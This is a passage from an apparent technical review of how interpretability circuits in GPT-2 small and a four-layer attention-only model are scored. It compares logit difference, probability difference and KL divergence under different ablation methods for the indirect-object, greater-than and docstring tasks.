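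The circuit could also be badly wrong on a few prompts. If it copied the full model on 89.4% of prompts and swapped the two names' probabilities on the other 10.6%, its average logit difference would be 3.24, the reported value. Its KL divergence would be about 0.21 nats, half the reported value. These swaps would be a serious failure at the task itself. We can't determine from the 79% and 0.44 nats alone how much of each problem the circuit has.

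We also can't turn 0.44 nats into a percentage explained, because that requires the KL divergence of a fully ablated model on the same prompts, which Conmy and colleagues don't give. Suppose again that the two names together have half of the probability. If full ablation only made the two names equally likely, the baseline would be 0.31 nats and the circuit would score −44%. If it reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.001, the baseline would be at least 2.7 nats and the circuit would score at least 84%. The second case is probably nearer the truth, because the replacement prompts contain three other names and nothing that favors "Mary". This is a guess, but someone could measure the baseline in minutes.

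### What the ablation leaves for the circuit to do

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the logit difference fixed and varied the rest of the test. Most of their results are in charts, so the table gives the direction of each change instead of exact values.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
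| Use values from one prompt instead of an average | Lower, though the difference is not statistically significant for edges |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts in mean ablation | Rises steadily |
| Use prompts that name the subject first instead of the indirect object | Higher |
| Divide on each prompt and then average, instead of the reverse | Much higher |

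Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges and token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues consider ablating edges at specific token positions the test that best matches the hypothesis, and it gives a median score well over 100%. This test cuts more connections than ablating heads does, so the logit difference in favor of the right name grew as the researchers removed more of the model. Conmy and colleagues also ablated edges and got 79%, but they used values from single prompts and did not distinguish token positions, both of which lower the score.

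Larger reference sets give higher scores, even though the size of the set has nothing to do with the circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template. An average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which could be the reason, though Miller and colleagues do not test this.

The spread between prompts may be the more worrying result. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extreme scores occur on prompts where the full model's own logit difference is close to zero, but this doesn't explain the wide middle range. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

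They also argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply that information as well.

The target quantity then determines whether the score reflects a circuit's failure to supply this information. Circuit A in the previous section matched the full model's logit difference exactly but gave the two names barely more probability than the ablated model did. For "output a name" to count as part of the circuit's job, the ablation must remove this information and the target quantity must change when it is missing. Zero ablation removes the information, but the logit difference can stay the same without it.

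In the single-prompt replacement that Conmy and colleagues used, the replacement prompt also ends where a name should follow, so it supplies the expectation of a name, but it introduces names of its own. If some of the probability goes to "Alice" because Alice was in the replacement prompt, KL divergence counts this as an error, while the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change.

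Miller and colleagues demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. The model computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. It uses one of its edges only for information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under zero ablation the circuit must include the edge. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Conmy and colleagues searched with replacements from other prompts but counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and their algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the reference circuit and had every algorithm work on edges, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

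### Fitting the replacement values

If the choice of replacement value has such a large effect, one response is to look for the best possible value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a component's output with whichever constant leaves the ablated model closest to the full one:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(full model, model with the component fixed at a).

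They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output, and measure closeness in KL divergence on the indirect-object task.

Li and Janson argue that ablation damages a model in two ways. It deletes the information a component carried, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, for instance by making later heads behave as if the sentence were about Alice. Replacing the component's output with a constant deletes all its information about the particular prompt, and choosing the best constant keeps the spoofing small.

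No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over fixed values, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best fixed value. For the median head or MLP on this task, the KL divergence under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation.

Li and Janson then compared the hand-written circuit with circuits that a search algorithm had optimised for low KL divergence. Under mean ablation and two other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less divergence. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. So how close the hand-written circuit looks to the best available depends on the ablation method, even when the target is always KL divergence.

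Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods exaggerate the circuit's errors through spoofing. The same numbers could also arise because optimal ablation gives the circuit an easier task, much as mean ablation does compared with zero ablation. Wang and colleagues left out components that do the same job on every prompt, such as making a name likely, and a constant fitted to this task can do that job instead. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the fitted constants may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

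One of the circuits in their search results reached 0.22 nats with 385 edges, using replacement values from the same sentence with different names, which is close to what Conmy and colleagues used. The prompts were different, so the comparison with 0.44 nats is rough, but it suggests that a circuit of 1,041 edges could get well below 0.44.

When ablation uses fitted constants, their values also depend on the target quantity. Mueller and colleagues include optimal ablation in their benchmark, but fit the constants to minimise cross-entropy loss on the task. This pushes towards the right answer even on prompts where the full model prefers the wrong one, whereas fitting to KL divergence reproduces the model's mistakes as far as possible. Two studies that both report "optimal ablation" could therefore replace the same heads with different values.

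### Prompts where the explanation fails

The three-step algorithm should drop both names when each occurs twice, leaving no name to output. To test the full model on such prompts, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they added the same sentence with John in place of Mary.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
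|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject (John) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object (Mary) | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The repeated "Mary" makes the model less accurate, as the algorithm predicts, but the model still ranks the right name higher on more than three quarters of the prompts, so it must be using something the algorithm leaves out. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now also attend to the second "Mary", and left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts for later work.

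Percentages can mislead when the circuit is scored on these prompts, because the full model's logit difference is now only 1.23. A circuit that kept its original logit difference of 3.10 would score 252% because it had left out whatever lowers the full model's logit difference.

The control prompts affect the two target quantities differently. An extra mention of John raises the logit difference by 3% and the probability of the right name by a fifth. If we treat the averages as a single prompt, the answer mass rises from about 0.50 to 0.61 while Mary's share of it stays at 97%. The extra sentence would therefore hardly matter in a study based on logit difference but would be a clear improvement in one based on loss. An extra mention of Mary lowers her share to 77% but changes the answer mass little, from 0.50 to 0.47.

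The circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts from the original task. To find the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on a million pairs of prompts. Each pair had an input prompt and a replacement prompt that supplied the ablated values. In one version of the test, the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. In the other, any prompt could be paired with any replacement.

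| KL divergence in nats | Same place and object | Any replacement prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 14.64 |

The matched test resembles the one by Conmy and colleagues, and its mean divergence of 0.59 nats is not far from their 0.44. For 1% of pairs, the divergence is at least 2.49 nats, about four times the mean.

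uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the second test on the grounds that nothing in Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the place or the object, so changing them in the replacement prompt should do no harm. The reply that follows from Miller and colleagues' argument is that a different replacement sets a different task. Mixing in activations from a sentence about a garden and a drink may disturb parts of the prediction that the explanation never covered.

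The figures in the right-hand column may also be unreliable. For two of the ten worst pairs, the listed outputs rank the correct name first for both the model and the circuit. One of these pairs has a reported divergence of 13.35 nats. For that to be right, the circuit would have to give "Erica" a probability of roughly one in a million, but the top token out of 50,000 must have a probability of at least one in 50,000. Either the divergences or the listed outputs must be wrong for these pairs.

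The worst matched pairs don't have this problem, and they are more informative about the circuit. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The full model's top token is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", more than 6 logits ahead of any other token, and the divergence is 7.07 nats. The circuit's top token is the subject's name in all ten of the listed worst cases. In three of them the replacement prompt also contains that name, so the ablation itself may have helped cause the error, but that can't explain the other seven.

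All ten use the same sentence template, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the dataset's eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that heads outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they have not identified any such heads.

In these failures, the circuit picks the wrong person rather than harmlessly shifting probability between words like "the" and "a". The circuit was supposed to explain how the model avoids this mistake. The logit difference is strongly negative on each of these prompts, so checking prompts individually would reveal every error, but averaging over all prompts hides them.

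## The greater-than circuit and other number completions

The indirect-object task has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, but other tasks have dozens of each, so a difference between two logits can't cover them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies such a task in GPT-2 small. The model reads a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" and must continue it with a two-digit number. Only numbers from 18 to 99 make sense.

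GPT-2 does this well. Hanna and colleagues tested it on 10,000 prompts with 120 nouns, from "war" to "pilgrimage". The probability of a number jumps just after the start year and falls 15 to 20 years later, which probably reflects how long such events last in the training text. The model's most likely token was always a valid year. Top-answer accuracy is therefore of little use here, because a circuit that always answered "99" would also score 100%.

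### What probability difference measures

Hanna and colleagues chose the probability difference as their target: the total probability of all later years minus that of the start year and all earlier ones. Let m be the answer mass, here the total probability on two-digit numbers, and s the share of it that goes to later years. Then

PD = m·s − m·(1 − s) = m(2s − 1).

A circuit's probability difference can fall either because numbers become less likely or because probability moves from later years to earlier ones. The table compares probability difference with other target quantities. For logit difference, it uses a grouped version, ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the ratio between the total probabilities of later and earlier years.

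| Change in the output | Grouped logit difference | Probability difference | Loss on one particular year | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers become less likely | No effect | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Probability moves from later to earlier years | Changes | Changes | Usually changes | Changes |
| Probability moves from 1525 to 1518 | No effect | No effect | Changes if the text has either year | Changes |
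| Probability moves between words that are not numbers | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes |

Probability difference falls between logit difference and the full next-token loss. It depends on how much total probability the model gives each set of years, but not on how that probability is spread within the set. That seems reasonable for this task because the prompts come from a template and describe no real war. They have no actual next token, so computing a loss would require picking an end year arbitrarily.

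The drawback is that a model could score 100% without reading the start year, again by always answering "99". Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. They point out that a sharp cutoff shows that the output depends on the start year, though it isn't part of the greater-than operation.

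When logit difference is extended to sets of answers, unequal set sizes can affect the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, add up the logits of all later years and subtract the logits of all earlier ones. With a start year of 41, this subtracts the sum of 41 logits from the sum of 58, so a component that raises the logit of every two-digit number by 1 adds 17 to the measure. With a start year above 50, the same component would lower it. Such a component has no effect on the difference between two logits, and averaging the logits within each set would remove its effect here too.

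### The circuit and its score

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done for the indirect-object task, but they measured changes in probability difference. They took replacement values from the same prompt with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01, so "1517" became "1501".

The resulting circuit contains seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the final position. Three of the MLPs then raise the logits of later years, and the remaining one contributes mostly through those three. In an extended version, Hanna and colleagues also traced the heads' inputs back to the start of the model.

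They tested each version by feeding the 01 prompt to everything outside it.

| | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.7% | 6.0% |
| Circuit | 72.7% | 8% |
| Extended circuit | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Circuit ablated, rest intact | −36.6% | – |

On the same outputs, the circuit achieves about 89% of the full model's probability difference and 133% of its cutoff sharpness. The higher sharpness suggests that the circuit distributes probability among the years differently from the full model, which the main score, probability difference, can't show.

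The score also doesn't show how the circuit loses 9 points. In the full model, later years lead earlier ones by 81.7 points, so the total probability of later years must be between 81.7% and about 91%. For the circuit, the range is 72.7% to about 86%. The circuit might have moved probability from later years to earlier ones or to tokens that aren't numbers, and either shift could produce the same average probability difference.

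The 89% is measured from a score of zero, but the ablated model probably scores below zero because the 01 prompt makes it favour years soon after 01, most of which are too early for the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues don't give a score for the fully ablated model. If we used the −36.6% from the last row instead, the circuit would recover 92% rather than 89%.

This baseline also varies a lot between prompts. If the original start year is 1502, changing it to 1501 hardly alters which answers are right, so even an empty circuit would do well. If the start year is 1590, almost everything the ablated model predicts is wrong. An average over start years therefore includes some prompts on which the test is very easy.

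Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the last two digits, and 88.9% on a similar sentence about price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. They call some of these percentages "loss recovery", which could be read as referring to cross-entropy loss, but the evaluation they describe uses probability difference.

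GPT-2 gets some related prompts wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it still predicts a later year, and the same circuit recovers over 90% of this behaviour. Ablating parts of the circuit makes the model better at this task, so a high score means the circuit reproduces the model's mistake.

### The same circuit scored on KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the extended circuit as a list of edges, as they did for the indirect-object circuit. In the original version, all earlier components could influence where the middle-layer heads attend. Those connections would have made up more than half of the list, so they kept only the ones from early MLPs. Their version has 262 edges, about 0.8% of the model's total. On 100 prompts, it has a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model, and a KL divergence of 0.078 nats.

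The first result is 86% of the full model's score, close to the 88% for Hanna and colleagues' extended circuit. The second means that, for tokens sampled from the full model's predictions, the geometric mean of the ratio of the circuit's probability to the full model's is about 92%.

Unlike logit difference, probability difference can't go far wrong while the KL divergence is small. Each token counts towards it with a weight of +1, −1 or 0, so it can't change by more than the sum of all the absolute changes in probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that sum:

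|PD(p) − PD(q)| ≤ Σ |p(t) − q(t)| ≤ √(2 · D(p, q)).

With an average divergence of 0.078 nats, the average error in probability difference is at most 40 points. The measured gap between the averages is 12 points. A gap of that size requires a divergence of only 0.007 nats, so most of the 0.078 nats could reflect something else.

The amount depends on where the lost probability went. The table shows two possibilities, with invented probabilities that match the reported scores. The last column is the KL divergence calculated from the three groups' totals, assuming every prompt has these values.

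| | Later years | Earlier years | Other tokens | Probability difference | KL from group totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 84% | 0 |
| Circuit that favours earlier years more | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 72% | 0.029 |
| Circuit that makes all numbers less likely | 0.746 | 0.026 | 0.229 | 72% | 0.056 |

The first case would leave 0.049 nats and the second 0.022, which would have to come from differences within the groups or between prompts, such as a shift from 1525 to 1518. Hanna and colleagues measured a higher cutoff sharpness, which is a sign of such shifts. The shifts matter for explaining how GPT-2 predicts plausible durations, but not for explaining how it avoids impossible end years.

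Hanna and colleagues also considered KL divergence. They suggest it for tasks where performance is hard to quantify, but otherwise find it harder to interpret and less targeted at the task. They also advise writing prompts that make the model put as much probability as possible on the candidate answers. When the total probability of those answers is close to 1, KL divergence picks up fewer differences that are irrelevant to the task.

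The same paper reports a KL divergence of 0.44 nats for the indirect-object circuit, but this doesn't make the greater-than circuit the better explanation. The replacement prompts for the indirect-object task changed all the names, while the 01 prompt changes one token and is still completed by a two-digit year. The ablated models therefore start at different distances from the full model, and Conmy and colleagues don't report those distances. For the greater-than task, Pinsker's inequality gives a rough idea of the distance. If the fully ablated model had a probability difference of −37%, its divergence would be at least 0.73 nats, and the circuit would score at least 89% on KL divergence.

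### Replacing a number with noise or with another number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separately measured how much of a KL divergence comes from whether the model writes a number and how much comes from which number it writes. Their prompts have the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where [N] is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually continues with another number, as in "20-30". This second number tends to be round, and larger than N but not hugely larger.

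To find out which attention heads use N, they replaced heads' outputs in GPT-2 small with values from one of two comparison inputs. The first was the same prompt with a different number. The second was the original prompt with random noise added to the vector that represents the number, as in causal tracing. The last token of the prompt is a hyphen, so information about N can reach the prediction only through attention heads.

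The intact model completes these prompts with a number 88.1% of the time. When all heads receive noisy input, this falls to 26.9%. The KL divergence between the intact model's output and the noisy output is 2.328 nats, and 0.883 nats over numbers alone. When all heads instead receive input from another number, the model still writes a number 88.1% of the time, but the total divergence rises to 3.108 nats and the divergence over numbers alone to 3.393 nats.

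The divergence over numbers, 3.393, can be larger than the total because the chain rule weights it by the full model's probability of a number, 0.881. Its contribution to the total is therefore 0.881 × 3.393 = 2.989. The next table applies the same calculation to all the reported results, including those for two single heads. Heads are numbered by layer and position, counting from zero, so 5.6 is head 6 in layer 5.

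| Heads replaced | Comparison input | Total KL | From number or not | From which number | Remainder | Probability of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Noise | 2.328 | 0.829 | 0.778 | 0.721 | 26.9% |
| All | Another number | 3.108 | 0.000 | 2.989 | 0.119 | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | Noise | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 82.5% |
| 5.6 | Another number | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 88.0% |
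| 6.1 | Noise | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 83.9% |
| 6.1 | Another number | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 88.3% |

The values in the "number or not" column are calculated from the average probabilities as if they came from a single prompt, so they can be too low but not too high. The remainder therefore includes variation between prompts as well as changes among the other tokens.

With another number as the comparison input, 96% of the KL divergence comes from the choice of number, compared with only a third with noise. The total divergence is still higher with another number, probably because the model then confidently predicts numbers that suit the wrong N, while noise leaves its predictions uncertain. Ranking the two interventions by raw KL divergence would therefore suggest that swapping the number does more damage, even though it preserves more of the behaviour than noise, which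 mostly stops the model from writing a number at all.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise in either head makes a numerical completion 4 to 6 percentage points less likely, but giving the head input from a different number barely changes that probability. A head that only signals that the token is a number should behave this way, because its output would be the same for 20 and 70.

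The evidence fits head 6.1 better than head 5.6. Swapping the number in 5.6 still causes a divergence of 0.011 nats, mostly in the choice of number, so this head seems to also carry a little information about N. Both effects are small compared with the 61-point drop when all heads receive noisy input. The two heads are therefore only part of what makes the model write a number, unless other heads compensate when only one is disturbed.

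### How the comparison input sets the task

As in the indirect-object task, a circuit only has to explain the behavior that the comparison input removes. When that input contains a different number, the behavior is the choice of which number to write. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that keeping only heads 9.1 and 8.8 intact recovered 72.8% of the performance they measured, and keeping eight heads intact recovered 98.0%. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 are also in the greater-than circuit. Neither percentage measures how much the heads contribute to the model writing a number at all.

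The same applies to the greater-than scores. Probability difference depends on the answer mass, but the 01 prompt also ends where a two-digit year should follow, so the ablation should remove little of that mass. Even with the circuit ablated, a probability difference of −36.6% means that at least 36.6% of the probability is on two-digit numbers. The 89% therefore mainly measures the preference for later years over earlier ones when a year is due. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 are not in the circuit, as we would expect if they signal that a number comes next.

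Zhang and Nanda tested this task with both kinds of comparison input. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the original output of one head at a time, and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table lists the heads whose restoration improved each score.

| Quantity | Start year changed to 01 | Noise added to the start year |
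|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability of later years | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Head 6.1 appears only with noise, which agrees with the other experiment despite the different prompts. Restoring it improves the probability of later years and the KL divergence but makes the logit difference worse. The way Zhang and Nanda sum logits could explain this. A head that raises the logits of all numbers equally makes later years more probable, but it can raise or lower the summed logit difference, depending on the start years in the sample.

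Zhang and Nanda put little trust in their noise results, which they describe as extremely noisy. They suspect noise breaks the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, and found signs of this on the indirect-object task. The name mover heads normally give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead, the heads attended just as strongly, but to the other name.

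So noise might lower the probability of a number partly by disrupting the model in general. A better test of heads 5.6 and 6.1 would take the replacement values from a real prompt without a number, such as "The organization estimates that long-". The model would then receive normal activations from a context that doesn't require a number. If the two heads do what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect, the probability of a number should still fall.

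Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point with prompts about political leaders. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the answer a country, because the model uses those for both prompts. They advise varying every part of the hypothesis when testing a finished circuit. For the greater-than task, that would mean testing the choice of year by changing only the start year, and testing the rest by using a sentence that doesn't lead to a number.

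Researchers who use automated methods still face this choice. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) searches for circuits without comparison prompts, on tasks that include greater-than. It replaces part of each component's output with random noise that has the same mean and variance as that component's outputs on a batch of prompts. If the batch contains only greater-than prompts, the noise still preserves the information that a two-digit year comes next, as mean ablation would.

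## The docstring circuit in a four-layer model

Like the indirect-object task, completing a docstring has one right answer, but it has many plausible wrong ones. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how a small model completes docstrings, using a version of logit difference that covers all the wrong answers at once. Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, later scored the full model and five circuits on both this metric and KL divergence.

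### The task and the hand-written circuit

A docstring is a description that programmers write inside a Python function. One common style has a line for each argument, or input, in the order in which the function's definition lists them. Here is an invented prompt of the kind used in the study, with random words as descriptions:

```
def draw(self, path, owner, width, height, depth, mode):
    """green river table

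    :param width: open music
    :param height: cold letter
    :param
```

The next token should be "depth", the argument that follows "height" in the definition. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and was trained on ordinary text and Python code.

On simpler prompts the model picks the right argument about 75% of the time, but it could be counting lines or choosing the first argument that has no description. Heimersheim and Janiak added arguments like "path" and "owner" so that both shortcuts fail. On these harder prompts the model is right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess among the six arguments, and its average logit difference is 0.5.

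The circuit has eight heads. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "height" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 passes this on to "depth". At the end of the prompt, head 1.4 also attends to the last argument described, again "height", and copies it to the final position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then attend to the argument that follows "height" and raise its logit. They attend about twice as much to the right argument as to the others, which fits the model's modest success rate. The other four heads have supporting roles.

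Heimersheim and Janiak found most of these heads by measuring changes in logit difference but scored the finished circuit on accuracy. The circuit was right 42% of the time when every other head's output was replaced by its value on a prompt with different names. That is 64% of the way from guessing to the full model's accuracy. Adding head 1.0 raised the circuit's accuracy to 48%, and adding two more heads raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so this model also contains heads that lower its accuracy on the task.

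### Comparing the answer with its strongest rival

The logit difference for this task is

LD = z(correct) − max z(w), over every wrong name w on a list.

The list contains all the other argument names in the definition and the docstring, plus the names in the replacement prompt. For one prompt that Miller and colleagues print in full, the list has 13 names, and eight of them come only from the replacement prompt. The maximum is computed separately for each output, so the name that produces it may differ between the full model and the circuit on the same prompt.

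A positive score means the right name beats every name on the list. An average over the wrong answers, like the one in the letter-counting study, doesn't guarantee this. Including the replacement names also reveals a kind of error that a fixed pair of names would miss. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any prompt to supply the replacement values, seven of the ten worst cases they list used the same replacement prompt, which had an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", though none of the original prompts contained the word.

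Taking the maximum over the wrong names also means that a model with no information about the answer scores below zero on average. Suppose the logits of the right name and 13 wrong ones are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The right name's logit is then 1.67 below the highest wrong one on average. A circuit can therefore have a negative score without systematically favoring any wrong name.

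Even with a fixed answer mass, this logit difference leaves the loss largely open. If the right name leads its strongest rival by d, the part of the loss that comes from the 13 wrong names lies between

ln(1 + exp(−d)) and ln(1 + 13 exp(−d)).

For d = 0.48, the range is 0.48 to 2.20 nats. The lower end applies when only one wrong name is a serious competitor and the upper end when all 13 are equally strong.

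Tokens outside the list can matter too. On one prompt in the data of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the right answer is "files" and the full model's second choice is "file", only 1.8 logits behind. "File" is not an argument in either prompt, so a circuit could raise its logit until it became the top answer and still have a perfect logit difference, even though the loss and the KL divergence would get worse.

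### Six sets of scores

Heimersheim and Janiak also suggested which connections between their heads matter, but they had no software for ablating single edges and never tested those connections. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the list of connections from the descriptions in the post. They left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, whose contribution is the same on every docstring prompt, so the ablation doesn't change it. They took the replacement values from prompts with random names in both the definition and the docstring.

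The other three circuits come from an automated search that removes a connection if doing so worsens the chosen target by less than a threshold.

| Circuit | Edges | Average logit difference | KL divergence from full model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Hand-written heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Hand-written edge list | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
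| Found by search on KL, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Found by search on KL, threshold 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Found by search on logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The −0.62 for the hand-written heads is compatible with the 42% success rate in the original post, though it looks much worse. If logit differences are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of about 3.1, an average of 0.48 means the right name leads on 56% of prompts, and an average of −0.62 means it leads on 42%. Heimersheim and Janiak reported these same two success rates. On the same assumption, the edge list would be right about 30% of the time. Nobody has published the actual spread, so this is only a consistency check.

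### The edge list does badly on both quantities

The edge list's average logit difference is 2.1 below the full model's. Its KL divergence is 1.1 nats, so it gives tokens sampled from the full model about a third of their original probability, as a geometric mean. Either quantity is enough to conclude that these 37 edges don't reproduce the model. Both quantities also rank all five circuits in the same order.

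This agreement is easier to get here than on the indirect-object task, where the wrong name was too unlikely for errors in its logit to affect the KL divergence much. In the docstring model, the right answer is on average only about 1.6 times as likely as the strongest rival, so the rival often has enough probability for errors in its logit to matter. The logit difference also covers about a dozen names instead of one, so it comes closer to measuring the whole distribution.

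Tests on individual prompts support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues compared the edge list with the full model one prompt at a time. The edge list had the higher logit difference on only 10% of prompts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were equally good. When they ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, the remaining score was still statistically related to the full model's, which suggests that some of the relevant information travels outside the 37 edges.

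In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's data, the circuit's average divergence was 1.38 nats when the replacement prompts were matched to the originals, and for 1% of pairs it was at least 4.57 nats. The full model's top answer was right in all of the ten worst cases with matched prompts. In six of them, the circuit's top answer was an argument the docstring had already described, such as "height" in the example above. In those six cases, the circuit failed to find the next argument, which is the behavior it was supposed to explain.

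Shi and colleagues did find that the edge list matched the full model's logit difference better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, about eleven times as many as the edge list has. But the share of the behaviour it recovers is again unknown without scores for a fully ablated model. Dividing the edge list's −1.6 by the full model's 0.48, as Wang and colleagues would, gives −333%. If the fully ablated model scored −2, the edge list would recover 16% of the gap, and if it scored −6, 68%. The lower score is possible because the list of wrong answers includes the replacement prompt's own names.

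How well the docstring circuit holds up depends more on the ablation method than on the quantity it is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit on accuracy and on the probability of the right answer. When they ablated edges, it did significantly better with average replacement values than with values from a single prompt. They write that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more if they had tested it with averages, and less if they had used single-prompt values. Conmy and colleagues used only single-prompt values for both columns of their table.

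Miller and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply when they kept the circuit only at the token positions named in the original post, so heads in the circuit seem to contribute at other positions too. Conmy and colleagues used a more lenient test, keeping each edge at all positions, but the edge list still did badly. Their version also can't separate the two roles of head 1.4, because these occur at different positions.

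### A higher logit difference with a different distribution

The 258-edge circuit has a logit difference of 0.58, or 121% of the full model's, but it does not reproduce the full model's output distribution. Its KL divergence is 0.33 nats, so it assigns tokens sampled from the full model about 72% of the probability that the full model assigns them.

The small gap in average logit difference can't account for this divergence. If the circuit's logit difference were 0.10 higher than the full model's on every prompt and nothing else changed, the divergence would be about 0.001 nats. As with the indirect-object circuit, the rest could come from a change in the total probability of names or from errors that cancel when averaged across prompts.

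Errors that cancel in the average logit difference could produce almost all of the KL divergence. Suppose two names share all the probability and the full model's logit difference is 0.48 on every prompt. If the circuit's logit difference is 1.9 too high on half the prompts and 1.7 too low on the other half, its average is 0.58 and the KL divergence is about 0.34 nats. The circuit would then give the wrong name the higher logit on half the prompts. The published averages don't show whether the 258-edge circuit does this.

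Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 improved the full model, so the circuit may overshoot because it leaves out some of what those heads do. The overshoot could also be chance. Heimersheim and Janiak worked with batches of 50 prompts, and with errors of the size just described, the average over a batch would have a standard error of about 0.25, more than twice the overshoot.

Whatever the cause, the circuit came from a search on KL divergence, which does not reward exceeding the full model's logit difference. The search on logit difference found a circuit with a logit difference of 0.32, below the full model's. These two circuits therefore don't illustrate Conmy and colleagues' concern that a search on logit difference can produce circuits that outdo the model, though the concern is reasonable and is part of why they prefer KL divergence.

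### Why the table doesn't show which target is better

The table does not show whether a search should aim for low KL divergence or high logit difference, because which target comes out ahead depends on the threshold chosen for the KL search. The 258-edge circuit found on KL beats the 98-edge circuit found on logit difference in both columns, but it has 2.6 times as many edges, and a circuit that includes more of the model can usually match the model more closely. The 34-edge circuit, also found on KL, does worse than the 98-edge one in both columns.

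Setting equal thresholds wouldn't fix this, because one is in nats and the other in logits. Close to the full model, the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in logit difference:

KL ≈ s(1 − s)δ² / 2,

where δ is the change and s is the right name's share of the probability it splits with its strongest rival. At the model's average logit difference, s is 0.62. A change of 0.067, the threshold for the search on logit difference, then costs about 0.0005 nats, a tenth of the lower KL threshold. The conversion is different further from the full model, and an edge can also affect KL through other tokens, so no fixed exchange rate exists.

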